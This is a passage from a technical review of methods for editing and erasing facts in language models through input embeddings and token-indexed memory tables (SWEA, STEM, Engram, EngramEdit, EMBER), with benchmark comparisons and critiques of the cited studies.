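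These rankings are provisional because in each comparison the winning method came from the researchers who ran the tests, and neither KLOD nor GLIME appears in the other's tests. Results for the same method also vary between laboratories. When Llama 3 8B generated free text after 3,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit succeeded on 94% of prompts in Yang and colleagues' test and 67% in Jeong and colleagues' test. Different scoring may explain part of this gap.

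Tests that make thousands of edits are weak evidence about changing a single fact, since methods that fail them can do well after one edit. The 2025 single-edit tests on QAEdit are more relevant. In those tests, ROME did best on Llama 3, fine-tuning did best on Llama 2, and ROME, fine-tuning and MEMIT were within one percentage point of each other on Mistral.

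## What happens when the entity's input embedding is changed?

ROME and its successors recognise an entity by how closely its hidden state resembles a stored key, so similar entities receive part of the shift. An editor can avoid this by acting earlier, where the model looks up each token's input embedding. The simplest stored edit adds a vector δ to the row for one token, t:

E′[t] = E[t] + δ

As long as the model doesn't also use the embedding matrix for output, it reads row t only when the exact token t appears in the text.

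### Editing a single row

To find δ, researchers train the model as usual but freeze almost all of its parameters. In *Concept Tokens* (2026), the training code sets the gradients of all embedding rows but one to zero before each update. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes teaching models new words in much the same way, and points out that the output stays identical when the new word is absent. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) initializes each new row with the embedding of an unrelated word, then trains it so that the frozen model's answers fit a chosen concept.

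These methods add rows that no existing text uses. An entity edit changes a token's existing row, so it is specific to the entity only if the token has no other use. If the tokeniser keeps "Prince" whole, editing its row affects every mention of the musician by that name, but it also affects mentions of Prince Charles. The same limit applies to subtracting features from a row, as Suslik and colleagues do to remove knowledge.

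Entities whose names span several tokens are harder to edit this way. To edit San Francisco, an editor has to change the row for "San", the row for "Francisco" or both. The model also uses the first row for San Diego and San Antonio, and the second for Francisco Goya. The editor could penalise changes to those names during training, but would have to list them all, and a common token may appear in thousands of names. In Llama-2, the tokens for the Eiffel Tower include "E" and "el", which also appear in many unrelated words.

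Even a small change to a shared row may do harm. In *Adaptation, Sensitivity, and Introspection*, a Stanford course project, O'Brien, Pondoc and Guman added noise to the embedding of one key word in GPT-2. The noisy embedding had the same length as the original and an average cosine similarity to it of about 0.95. Accuracy on 300 two-choice questions fell from 59.3% to 54.7%, so the model lost about half of its small advantage over guessing. But the difference is 14 answers, and the noise was random, whereas an editor chooses the direction of δ.

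One way to avoid this problem is to give the whole name its own token. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Tokens to Words* for words that Llama-2 7B normally splits into several tokens. They ran each word through the model and found the earliest layer at which the model could reproduce the word from the hidden state at its last token. They then mapped that state into the embedding space with a rotation fitted to existing tokens, and refined the result in a short training run that left the rest of the model frozen.

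On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. Averaging the embeddings of the old pieces instead gave 47.3%. Kaplan and colleagues wanted shorter inputs and did not edit any facts, but someone editing the model could shift a new embedding row for "San Francisco" without affecting "San Diego". The procedure doesn't work for every word, since the model failed to reproduce about 23% of multi-token words from any layer.

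### What tied embeddings add

In a model with tied embeddings, row t also determines how likely the model is to write token t. If h is the final hidden state, the token's score changes from E[t]·h to

E[t]·h + δ·h

For instance, where δ·h equals 2, the odds of the model writing the token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, every other token becomes less likely. This can happen in a text that never mentions the entity, so the output is no longer guaranteed to be identical.

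Training the shared row by next-token prediction may make this worse. Lopardo and colleagues tracked the gradients reaching the shared matrix during the first 1,000 training steps of OLMo-1B and found that those from the output side dominated. If they also dominate when someone trains one row of a finished model, the edit will mostly change how likely the model is to write the name, but this is an extrapolation from the start of training.

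The remedy is to separate the embedding matrix's input and output uses before editing. *Conditioned Natural Language Generation using only Unconditioned Language Model* (2020) did this with GPT-2 to steer the tone of its text. It adds the embedding of a word such as "positive" to every input row and leaves the output rows alone because changing both might cancel the effect. Untying the two uses requires a second copy of the matrix, which is a lot of storage if only a few rows differ. Keeping the shared matrix and storing the input shifts in a separate table takes less space and also allows lookup by whole names instead of single tokens.

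### How SWEA works

SWEA (subject word embedding altering), which Li and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in April 2025, uses such a table. The full method has four steps.

**Optimise.** The editor adds a trainable vector to the input embedding of each token in the subject's name. Together these vectors are e, and gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

L(e) = α KL(p[y | X] ‖ p[y | X̂]) + (β/N) Σⱼ −log p[y′ | prefⱼ ⊕ X̂]

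X is the sequence of input embeddings for the prompt, and X̂ is the same sequence with e added at the subject. The old object is y and the new one is y′. The first term penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without e. As written, it compares predictions for the old object, so it works slightly against the replacement, but its weight is low (α is 0.2 and β is 1 in the main tests). The second term falls as the new object becomes more likely. It averages over N short model-generated texts, pref₁ to pref_N, which the editor puts before the prompt so that the edit works in varied contexts.

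**Find the old fact.** The editor then estimates how much each dimension of the original embedding contributes to the old answer:

Attr(x) = (x\*/n) Σₖ ∂p(y | X, x := (k/n)x\*) / ∂x

Here x\* is the token's original embedding. The calculation scales it up from near zero to its full value in n = 20 steps. At each step it measures how strongly the probability of the old object responds to a small change in each dimension. A dimension's score is the average response multiplied by the dimension's value in x\*. Li and colleagues call the dimensions that score above 35% of the maximum "knowledge embedding dimensions".

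**Suppress it.** The stored vector is

e^S = e − γ (mask ⊙ x^S)

where x^S is the subject's original embedding, the mask is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With γ = 0.5, the edit halves the original value in those dimensions. Suppose a one-token subject has the embedding (0.8, −0.2, 0.4), the optimised vector is (0.1, 0.3, 0), and only the first dimension is selected. Then e^S is (−0.3, 0.3, 0), and the model receives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

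SWEA saves the editing embedding e^S under the token ids of the entity's name (2986_6033 for San Francisco) and adds it to the name's input embeddings when that sequence appears in a prompt. If several stored names match, it uses the longest.

Each name has only one entry, so editing the same subject again requires recomputing its vectors. The published pseudocode also applies only one match per text, so a sentence that mentions two edited entities would receive only one of the edits, though this should be easy to fix.

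The suppression step rests on Li and colleagues' doubtful assumption that particular dimensions of a name's input embedding correspond to particular facts. Geva and colleagues found very little information about an entity in its input embeddings, and it is hard to see what facts about the Eiffel Tower the embedding of the token "iff" could hold. The attribution score measures whether a dimension influences the answer, but a dimension could do that just by helping the model recognise the name. Suppression also comes after optimisation, so the loss is never computed on the vector that SWEA stores.

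The evidence for suppression is also weak. Without it, GPT-J's average accuracy on one set of tests about facts related to the edit fell from 64% to 53%. However, Li and colleagues' figures for SWEA without suppression match their MEMIT figures in every column, which suggests a copying error. In Llama-2, leaving out suppression lowered scores by at most 2 points. *主語埋め込みの編集による効率的な未知知識追加手法の検討* (北島 and 井之上 [Kitajima and Inoue], 2026), a Japanese study of adding facts that a model doesn't know, found practically no difference, with success rates of 86.7% with suppression and 86.2% without. There was less reason to expect a difference in that study, since there is no true old fact to suppress.

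Changing the entity's input embedding can change the model's answer even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. The changed embedding passes through every layer, so the optimiser only needs to find an input that leads those layers to the new answer. ROME's edits can also work in a different place from where the model stores the fact.

### SWEA's results

These are the CounterFact results after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns. PMET is a MEMIT-style editor from the same group.

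| Method | Score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GRACE | 26.7 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 83.0 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| PMET | 86.2 | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| SWEA | 91.2 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 79.0 |

SWEA outperforms other methods mostly in generalisation and specificity. It generalises well because a paraphrase nearly always contains the same name, which triggers the same vectors. On Llama-2 7B, it scored 89.6 overall, compared with 83.2 for PMET and 69.6 for MEMIT.

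Specificity fell from 83.5 to 79.0, which is odd because exact matching should not affect other names. The most likely explanation is that, with 10,000 subjects in the table, some of the neighbouring entities used to test specificity are edited subjects themselves or have names that contain an edited subject's name. If so, part of MEMIT's larger drop has the same cause.

The overall zsRE score is not very informative for GPT-J, because the unedited model's specificity was only 26.8, which would limit even a perfect editor to about 52. After 10,000 edits, SWEA scored 51.0 and MEMIT 50.2. SWEA's lead was larger in efficacy (96.0% against 92.7%) and generalisation (89.7% against 86.7%), and its specificity stayed at 26.8. SWEA did much worse on Llama-2, with 50.7% efficacy and 44.0% generalisation, although its efficacy was still the highest of the methods compared. So in Llama-2 the new object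 usually became more probable than the old one, as CounterFact requires, but it became the top prediction only about half the time.

Li and colleagues also edited GPT-J in successive batches. SWEA scored 93.22 after 100 batches of one edit each and 93.01 after two batches of 1,000, while the other methods' scores varied widely. SWEA's scores are stable because its entries for different names don't alter one another. Other methods that look edits up seem to be similarly stable. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single and successive edits in Llama-2 13B and Qwen3-14B. Retrieval-based editors performed well in both settings, while every method that changed the weights was near-perfect on single edits but much worse on successive ones.

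SWEA took 48% less time than MEMIT to compute 10,000 edits in GPT-J and 18% less in Llama-2. Matching names adds a delay of milliseconds when the model runs.

GPT-J (2021) and Llama-2 (2023) are both small by current standards, and the scores come from the usual tests, which can greatly overstate how well an edited model answers in its own words. The sample outputs are still encouraging. After an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, Llama-2 wrote that she was born in Oxford, while the version edited with GRACE still wrote France.

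Kitajima and Inoue independently tested SWEA on Llama-2-7b-chat, using facts new to the model, such as who edits the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*. SWEA's success rate of 86.7% was well below ROME's 97.2% and MEMIT's 97.1%, and two forms of fine-tuning reached 100%. They took the figures for the other methods from an earlier study, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. Still, SWEA's lead on CounterFact does not seem to carry over to new facts.

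### Does a detachable table count as permanent?

SWEA never changes the model's weights, so its edits are permanent only in the weakest sense. They last only while the model is used with the table and the matching code.

Li and colleagues present this detachability as an advantage. It probably is one for a company that corrects facts on its own servers, because faulty entries are easy to delete. But it is a serious drawback for a developer who releases a model's weights and wants the change to last.

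Such a developer could move the table into the model's files. For a one-token name in an untied model, adding e^S to the embedding row has the same effect as the table entry. For San Francisco, the developer could add two new rows containing the shifted embeddings and change the tokeniser to use their ids whenever the full name appears. The layers would then receive the same input as with SWEA. But a recipient could still undo the edit by restoring the old tokeniser. Some newer architectures, such as *STEM* (2026), build token tables into the layers.

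### Aliases and shared names

Because SWEA matches entities by spelling, an edit to "Bob Dylan" does not affect a question about "Robert Zimmerman". Li and colleagues suggest adding a list of aliases, but each alias would probably need its own vectors as well as its own key, because the stored vectors fit the tokens of one spelling. GPT-J's tokeniser can also give the same word different ids depending on whether a space precedes it, so "San Francisco" at the start of a text may need a separate entry.

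*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) includes a test of whether an edit carries over to aliases. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson. SWEA scored between 81% and 100% on this test, which is surprisingly high for a method without an alias list. This may be because aliases often contain the stored name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince".

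The same overlap causes errors in the other direction. An entry for San Francisco also applies to the San Francisco Giants, and an entry for York applies to New York. Preferring the longest match prevents this only if the longer name has an entry too.

How often one name fits several entities depends on the domain. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) tested tens of thousands of alternative place names (aliases) in a system for searching for people, and 3.4% of them referred to more than one place. The study also added the aliases to each place's text description and recomputed the vector that the search engine uses for it. The correct place then came first for 64% of aliases, up from 18%, but searches by standard name found the place in the top five about 2 percentage points less often. The system was a search engine, not a language model, but the choice between matching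 names and matching vectors is the same.

### Matching by vector instead

Systems that compare hidden states, such as GRACE, often respond to shared words instead of shared meaning, as Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues show in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2025). The hidden state for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to the one for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the one for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". A system that stores an edit for the first prompt may therefore apply it to the Portsmouth prompt and miss the paraphrase.

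A test on 500 CounterFact edits compared hidden states from an early layer. An unrelated prompt with similar wording was closer to the edit than a paraphrase was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2 7B and 10% for GPT-2 XL. In those cases, no single distance threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the unrelated prompt.

Their method, PENME, trains a small network to map hidden states into a space where distance follows meaning more closely. For two prompts at distance d, the training loss is

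½d² if they are paraphrases, and ½ max(0, m − d)² if they are unrelated

The first expression pulls paraphrases together, and the second separates unrelated prompts until they are at least m apart. Each edit gets its own threshold, equal to the largest distance to any of its training paraphrases plus a small margin. After training, the share of wrongly ordered cases fell to 6.4% for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT-2 XL and zero for Llama-2.

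The table compares PENME with GRACE and with MELO, which uses a similar codebook to switch small LoRA matrices on and off. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits on CounterFact and 1,000 on zsRE.

| Method | Model | Test set | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELO | GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 2.0% | 100% |
| MELO | GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 100% | 0.4% |
| GRACE | Llama-2 7B | CounterFact | 0.2% | 99.7% |
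| PENME | Llama-2 7B | CounterFact | 90.6% | 86.9% |
| PENME, trained on other facts | Llama-2 7B | CounterFact | 81.8% | 87.1% |

MELO's two results show the trade-off most clearly, since it missed nearly every paraphrase in one and applied its edits to nearly every unrelated prompt in the other. PENME avoids both extremes. The last row is the fairer test of it, because in the row above the network had trained on other prompts about the same edits. PENME's figures measure only whether it finds the right entry. It then returns a stored answer and stops the model, so it doesn't change how the model represents Pittsburgh.

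SWEA would distinguish Pittsburgh from Portsmouth, and it would match the paraphrase without any training. But its vectors apply to every question about Pittsburgh, including its population or mayor, whereas a system that matches whole prompts can in principle confine an edit to one relation. This may explain why SWEA's locality in Kitajima and Inoue's test was only 56.6%, if the test included other questions about the edited subjects. SERAC, which uses a trained classifier to decide whether a prompt falls within the scope of an edit, scored 100%. But its locality was 37% when Rizwan and colleagues tested it with Llama-2 on CounterFact, where the unrelated prompts closely resemble the edited ones.

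## Do models with token-indexed memory tables make entities easier to edit?

SWEA keeps its table outside the model. Some newer models learn similar tables in training, so an editor can look up which stored vectors a name uses. Early results suggest this makes it easier to change one entity without affecting others. But the main evidence comes from one study of one model, and names that share tokens or have several spellings remain a problem.

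### One row for each token

Google's Gemma 3n, designed for small devices, has per-layer embeddings, which give each token an extra vector in each layer that uses them. These vectors supplement the ordinary MLP layers and are fairly small. *STEM* notes that in one version each vector has 256 numbers, while the MLP layers are 16,384 wide.

STEM itself replaces part of the MLP layer with a table. Many newer models use a gated MLP layer, which has three matrices instead of two:

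y = W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Here x is the incoming hidden state, SiLU is a non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. STEM removes W_u and looks up a row instead:

y = W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ U[t])

U is the layer's own table, and t is the id of the current token. The row U[t] is the same in every sentence, but the gate, SiLU(W_g x), depends on context and scales each entry in the row before it reaches W_d. Suppose the row for "Spain" is (2, 0, 4), the row for "Germany" is (0, 3, 5), and the gate is (0.5, 1, 0). The input to W_d is then (1, 0, 0) for Spain and (0, 3, 0) for Germany. The rows also differ in their third entry, but the gate sets it to zero in this context.

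The gate needs access to context. In a 350-million-parameter model, replacing the up-projection matrix W_u with a token-indexed table raised the average score on eight tests from 49.7% to 50.9%, while replacing the gate matrix W_g lowered it to 49.1%.

If we view MLP layers as memories, the product inside the brackets is the key. A ROME edit leaks to entities with similar keys, but someone editing a STEM model can change the key for one token without changing the stored rows for other tokens.

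### Turning Spain into Germany

In STEM's main demonstration, the prompt is "Country: Spain. Capital:". The researchers leave the text unchanged, but at the token "Spain" they use the row for "Germany" instead in every layer with a table. The model then writes about Berlin instead of Madrid. For the prompt "The capital of Spain is", the same swap makes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens closely resemble those for a prompt about Germany.

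The effect is surprisingly strong, because by default only a third of the MLP layers have tables and the rest of the model still receives the input embedding for "Spain". But the swap replaces one country with another, so it would presumably change Spain's language and neighbours too. To change only the capital, an editor would have to compute a new row, for example by gradient descent, which the demonstrations don't do.

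Names often differ in length, so the researchers use several rules for matching tokens:

| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| Both names have the same number of tokens | Replace each row with its counterpart |
| The name in the prompt is longer | Pad the substitute, preferably on the left, or repeat its tokens |
| The substitute is longer | Use only its most informative tokens |
| Any lengths | Average the substitute's rows and use the result at every token |

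With these rules, a prompt about the United States of America led to text about Prague when the substitute was the Czech Republic, and about London when it was the United Kingdom. Substituting California produced a paragraph about Sacramento, but it wrongly placed the California Academy of Sciences there instead of in San Francisco.

*STEM* describes such edits as reliable, with little effect on anything else, but supports this only with examples. It reports no success rate and no scores for paraphrases or for other entities.

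The demonstrations also change the model only during a run. To make the swap permanent, an editor would have to overwrite the row for "Spain" in every table. That is simple for a one-token name but not for "United States of America", because overwriting the stored row for "of" would affect almost every English text the model processes. A run-time swap avoids this problem because it can replace the row for "of" at a single position in the text.

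### Engram: rows for short sequences

A table indexed by sequences of tokens can distinguish "San Francisco" from "San Diego". Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced one such design, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens as one sequence and the last three as another.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each sequence into a row number in a smaller table. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, so Engram has eight tables for each sequence length, each with its own hash function. Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all eight.

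Before the lookup, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This solves one of SWEA's problems, since a name at the start of a text no longer needs a separate entry. But "Apple" and "apple" then lead to the same entries.

The retrieved rows, joined end to end, form a vector e. A gate α then controls how much of e enters the hidden state h:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

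The layer adds α W_V e to the hidden state, after a small further processing step. W_K and W_V are trained matrices, d is the width of the hidden state, and norm rescales a vector to length √d. If we ignore the learned scaling inside norm, the gate α equals σ(√d cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. In Cheng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model, d is 2,560, so α is 0.99 when the cosine is 0.1 and 0.01 when it is −0.1. A fairly small change in direction can therefore open or close the gate.

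In that model, which has Engram in layers 2 and 15, Cheng and colleagues saw the gate open at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". This fits earlier evidence that a model's representation of an entity forms at the last token of its name. The representation also seems to form in earlier layers with Engram. At the last token of names, hidden states at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a comparable model without Engram.

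When the tables were switched off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This is the best evidence that the tables hold facts, but the model had never run without them in training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption rather than from missing facts.

Adding Engram also did little for factual recall. A model with Engram scored 50.7% on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 48.8% for a model of the same total size without it. On PopQA, another test of facts about entities, the scores were 19.4% and 19.2%. The gain was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. Engram may therefore mostly change where the model stores its facts, which would still be useful for editing.

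### Which models have these tables?

Several large models now have memory tables indexed by token sequences. DeepSeek has published the weights of one such model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The Qwen team describes another in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Cai, Wei and colleagues used a third, LongCat-Flash-Lite, for the editing experiments in *EngramEdit* (2026).

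| Model | Parameters in sequence tables | Other parameters | Where the vectors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | Layers 2 and 15, with a gate |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | Layer 2, with a gate |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 37.1 billion | Input embedding, no gate |

But a model can end up barely using its tables. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that this happened in two Metis-1.6 models. By the end of training, their gates were no higher than 0.0141, and the tables changed the hidden state by less than 1% of its size. The developers removed the tables before release. They point out that the models' first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens, so the tables had little to add. Editing table entries in such a model would have almost no effect on its outputs.

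### How EngramEdit changes an entry

Sequence tables create a difficulty that STEM does not have, because each entry depends on the words before a name as well as the name itself. The model looks up different sequences at "Spain" in "The capital of Spain" and "Spain's capital", so EngramEdit changes several entries for each fact.

1. **Collect wordings.** The model writes four paraphrases of the edit prompt, with different words before the entity's name.
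2. **Find a shift.** With the model frozen, gradient descent finds one vector that makes the new object likely in all five wordings when added to the table's output at the last token of the name. As in ROME, a penalty limits what else the shift changes.
3. **List the entries.** For each wording, the editor lists the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end at the last token of the name.
4. **Divide the shift.** The editor calculates a change for each entry so that the changes add up to roughly the right shift in every wording.

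The last step minimises

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A stands for a wording and each column for an entry, with a 1 where the wording uses the entry. The rows of U are the changes uⱼ, and the rows of B are the desired shifts. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common sequences, which unrelated texts are more likely to contain. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of these penalties, the solution is

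U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

For example, when a two-token name is too rare to appear in the frequency data, one wording with the default penalties gives the name's own entry 8% of the shift, the three-token sequence 31%, and the four-token sequence 57%. A question with different words before the name would receive only the 8%. With five wordings that each put different words before the name, the name's own entry gets 31%, because all five wordings use it.

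### EngramEdit's results

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and compared EngramEdit with methods that work on models like LongCat-Flash-Lite, whose MLP layers are divided into many "experts". MoEEdit adapts the approach of MEMIT and AlphaEdit to such models. Table fine-tuning trains the same kind of entries as EngramEdit by ordinary gradient descent, using only the original prompt. These are the CounterFact results:

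| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning of MLP weights | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Table fine-tuning | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

The two methods that edit table entries have the same specificity, which is far higher than that of the weight editors, so this advantage seems to come from where they store the edit. EngramEdit's lead in generalisation comes largely from its paraphrases. Table fine-tuning reached 90.7% with the same paraphrases, and EngramEdit reached only 75.0% without them. MoEEdit did worse with the paraphrases than without them.

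The length of the edited sequences also matters. Editing only four-token sequences gave 87.4% specificity but just 57.8% generalisation. When Cai and colleagues allowed changes to single-token embeddings as well as longer sequences, specificity fell from 85.2% to 74.6% and no other measure improved. Permanent edits to STEM may also have low specificity, because its rows all belong to single tokens.

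On zsRE, EngramEdit again led on efficacy (97.3%) and generalisation (93.7%), but it did more damage to unrelated answers than the weight editors did. It turned 5.3% of all unrelated answers from right to wrong, compared with 2.3% for MoEEdit and 0.6% for a form of fine-tuning that limits the size of each change. That 5.3% amounts to about one in eight of the unrelated answers that had been right.

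General abilities were mostly preserved after 5,000 CounterFact edits, with the average score on six language and knowledge tasks still over 96% of its original value. The largest drop was on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues suggest that edited entries may affect one sentence and not the other. Each task had only 100 examples, so small changes are hard to interpret.

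The usual tests behind these efficacy and generalisation scores don't require the model to write the answer itself, but MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several facts, does. With EngramEdit, the model answered about 25% of cases correctly when it reasoned in writing first, compared with under 9% for the next best method. Without written reasoning, its accuracy with EngramEdit was below 10% even on two-step questions. Writing out the steps probably helps because the model then names each entity and so looks up that entity's edited entries.

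### Where the edits are stored

Cai and colleagues store EngramEdit's changes separately instead of overwriting the model's tables, because unrelated sequences can share a hashed row. Each change is keyed to an exact token sequence and added to the table's output. On LongCat-Flash-Lite, EngramEdit is quite similar to SWEA, since both add vectors from an external table at the model's input. Its edits are also just as easy to undo. When Cai and colleagues switched off the entries for a fact (fewer than five on average), 5,228 of 5,850 previously successful answers failed, and on average the model favoured the old objects again.

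Only one method in the comparison wrote to the model's own hashed tables. It reached 40.7% generalisation and 66.6% specificity, but it also changed the entries for every token in the prompt, so shared rows may not be the main cause of these scores. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a compromise for storing facts about individual users, in which a separate file of about 88 kilobytes per user changes specific hashed rows and leaves everything else in the model unchanged.

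Cai and colleagues have not tested EngramEdit on a model with a gate, though they derive a version for one. In Engram, the same vector e determines the gate and the content, so an edit can change both. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses retrieved content that conflicts with the context. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome might therefore work in a short question and fail in a long text about Paris.

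### What the tables do not solve

The tables hold only part of a model's information about an entity. Engram's tables feed into two layers of a much larger network, and most of STEM's MLP layers are ordinary ones by default. An edited entry has to outweigh what the other layers contribute, just as SWEA's vectors must.

Aliases still need their own entries, as in SWEA, and a description such as "the tallest tower in Paris" would miss the entries for the Eiffel Tower. Even a paraphrase that uses the same name can miss every entry edited for its fact. This happened with about 2% of EngramEdit's test paraphrases, including those that activated only entries for other facts, and these paraphrases accounted for half of its failures to generalise.

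Entities can also share sequences. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, 433 edited facts shared at least one entry with another edited fact, and these accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompts. Sharing also affects facts that nobody meant to edit. After 2,000 edits, 567 of 17,534 previously correct answers about neighbouring entities had become wrong, and 80% of these errors occurred when the prompt activated only entries edited for other facts. Only the surrounding words can separate entities with the same name, such as the two Georgias. A gate could use the whole preceding text for this, but the tables in LongCat-Flash-Lite use at most the last four tokens.

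## Can knowledge of an entity be erased from its embeddings?

People sometimes want to remove all of a model's knowledge of a subject, for example because the material is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Suslik and colleagues argue that existing methods fail at this partly because they edit the MLP layers and overlook the input embeddings. Their method, EMBER (embedding erasure), subtracts part of those embeddings. It makes erased knowledge much harder to relearn, but some of its effect seems to come from confusing the model rather than removing information.

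### Erasure has no new answer

A replacement such as SWEA's succeeds when the model gives the new answer. Success is harder to define for erasure, because a model can stop giving the old answer while the knowledge is still in its weights. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues that many erasure methods add incorrect or irrelevant information and leave the old knowledge in place. However, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) used ROME and two other editors for erasure and found that they sometimes beat dedicated erasure methods, provided that the editor chose a suitable replacement for the old answer.

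Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had the true year been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. The erasure is complete if nobody could tell from the edited weights which year the model had learned:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

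Here θ is the original weights, U is the erasure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They erased a set of facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on 628 of them, and then tested it on 157 others that can't be inferred from those 628. The retraining can't teach the model these other facts, so any that come back must still have been in the weights. For facts learned in the original training, the model recovered at least 88% of its earlier accuracy after each of the three erasure methods they tried, one of which trained the model on wrong answers.

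### What the embeddings hold

Suslik and colleagues suspect that erased knowledge returns so easily partly because the embeddings still hold some of it. Earlier evidence for this is mixed. Geva and colleagues found few related words in the average of a name's embeddings, but more in the embedding of the best single token in each name. On average, 19% of that embedding's 50 top-scoring tokens were related to the subject in GPT-2 XL, and 29% in GPT-J. Both figures are well below those for later layers, even though choosing the best of several tokens inflates them.

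Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the token embeddings of RoBERTa, an older language model, into 200 clusters and found a wide variety of semantic information in them. But the embedding of "Hogwarts" can be close to that of "Dumbledore" without containing any facts about the school. Models can also work without meaningful embeddings. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes models whose input embeddings are made from images of the written tokens and then frozen, so any semantic structure has to arise in the layers.

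### How EMBER edits "Hogwarts"

To erase Harry Potter, EMBER starts with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the series and 300 from English Wikipedia in general. It takes the input embedding of every token that occurs in either set and puts these embeddings side by side in a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a direction that several tokens share. Each entry Y[i, t] is the amount of feature i in token t. Suslik and colleagues use 100 features for Gemma-2-2B-it and 200 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The program alternates between solving for Z with Y fixed and solving for Y with Z fixed. After each update of Y, it keeps the largest 1% of entries for each feature and sets the rest to zero, so that each feature applies to a small group of tokens, such as the names of characters in one series.

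Most of the features have nothing to do with Harry Potter. To find the ones that do, EMBER first computes a ratio for each feature:

ρ = (average size of Y over tokens found only in the Harry Potter sentences) / (average size of Y over tokens found only in the general sentences)

It discards features with a ratio below 2. Another language model then describes the tokens in each remaining feature without being told the subject, and in a separate step judges whether that description fits Harry Potter. The separation matters because a model given the subject might link a general feature for "wizard" or "magic" to the series. One embedding feature passed these checks in each model. In Gemma, the feature's tokens include "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore", "Voldemort" and "Hermione".

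EMBER then subtracts the selected features from each token's embedding:

e_t ← e_t − δ Σ Y[i, t] zᵢ

The sum covers only the features tied to the subject, and δ sets the strength. EMBER edits a token only if the token has some of those features and occurs in the Harry Potter sentences but not in the general ones.

For illustration, suppose that an embedding has just two numbers, the first for the Harry Potter feature and the second for everything else.

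| Token | Original | After δ = 1 | After δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hogwarts" | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−27, 1) |
| "Harry" | (0.1, 2) | (0, 2) | (−0.9, 2) |

A strength of 1 removes the feature exactly. A higher strength pushes the embedding in the opposite direction, which changes "Hogwarts" much more than "Harry", a word with other uses. Suslik and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 200 and chose the best one for each subject using a separate set of questions. On average, erasure improved steeply up to a strength of about 50.

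Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another way to find the features. These small networks rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features. An SAE trained on Gemma's hidden states found no usable feature for Harry Potter. Its features represented themes such as witchcraft, whereas the embedding feature consisted of proper nouns. SAEs trained on the embeddings found features for more subjects, but erased much less than EMBER did.

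### Is it the direction that matters?

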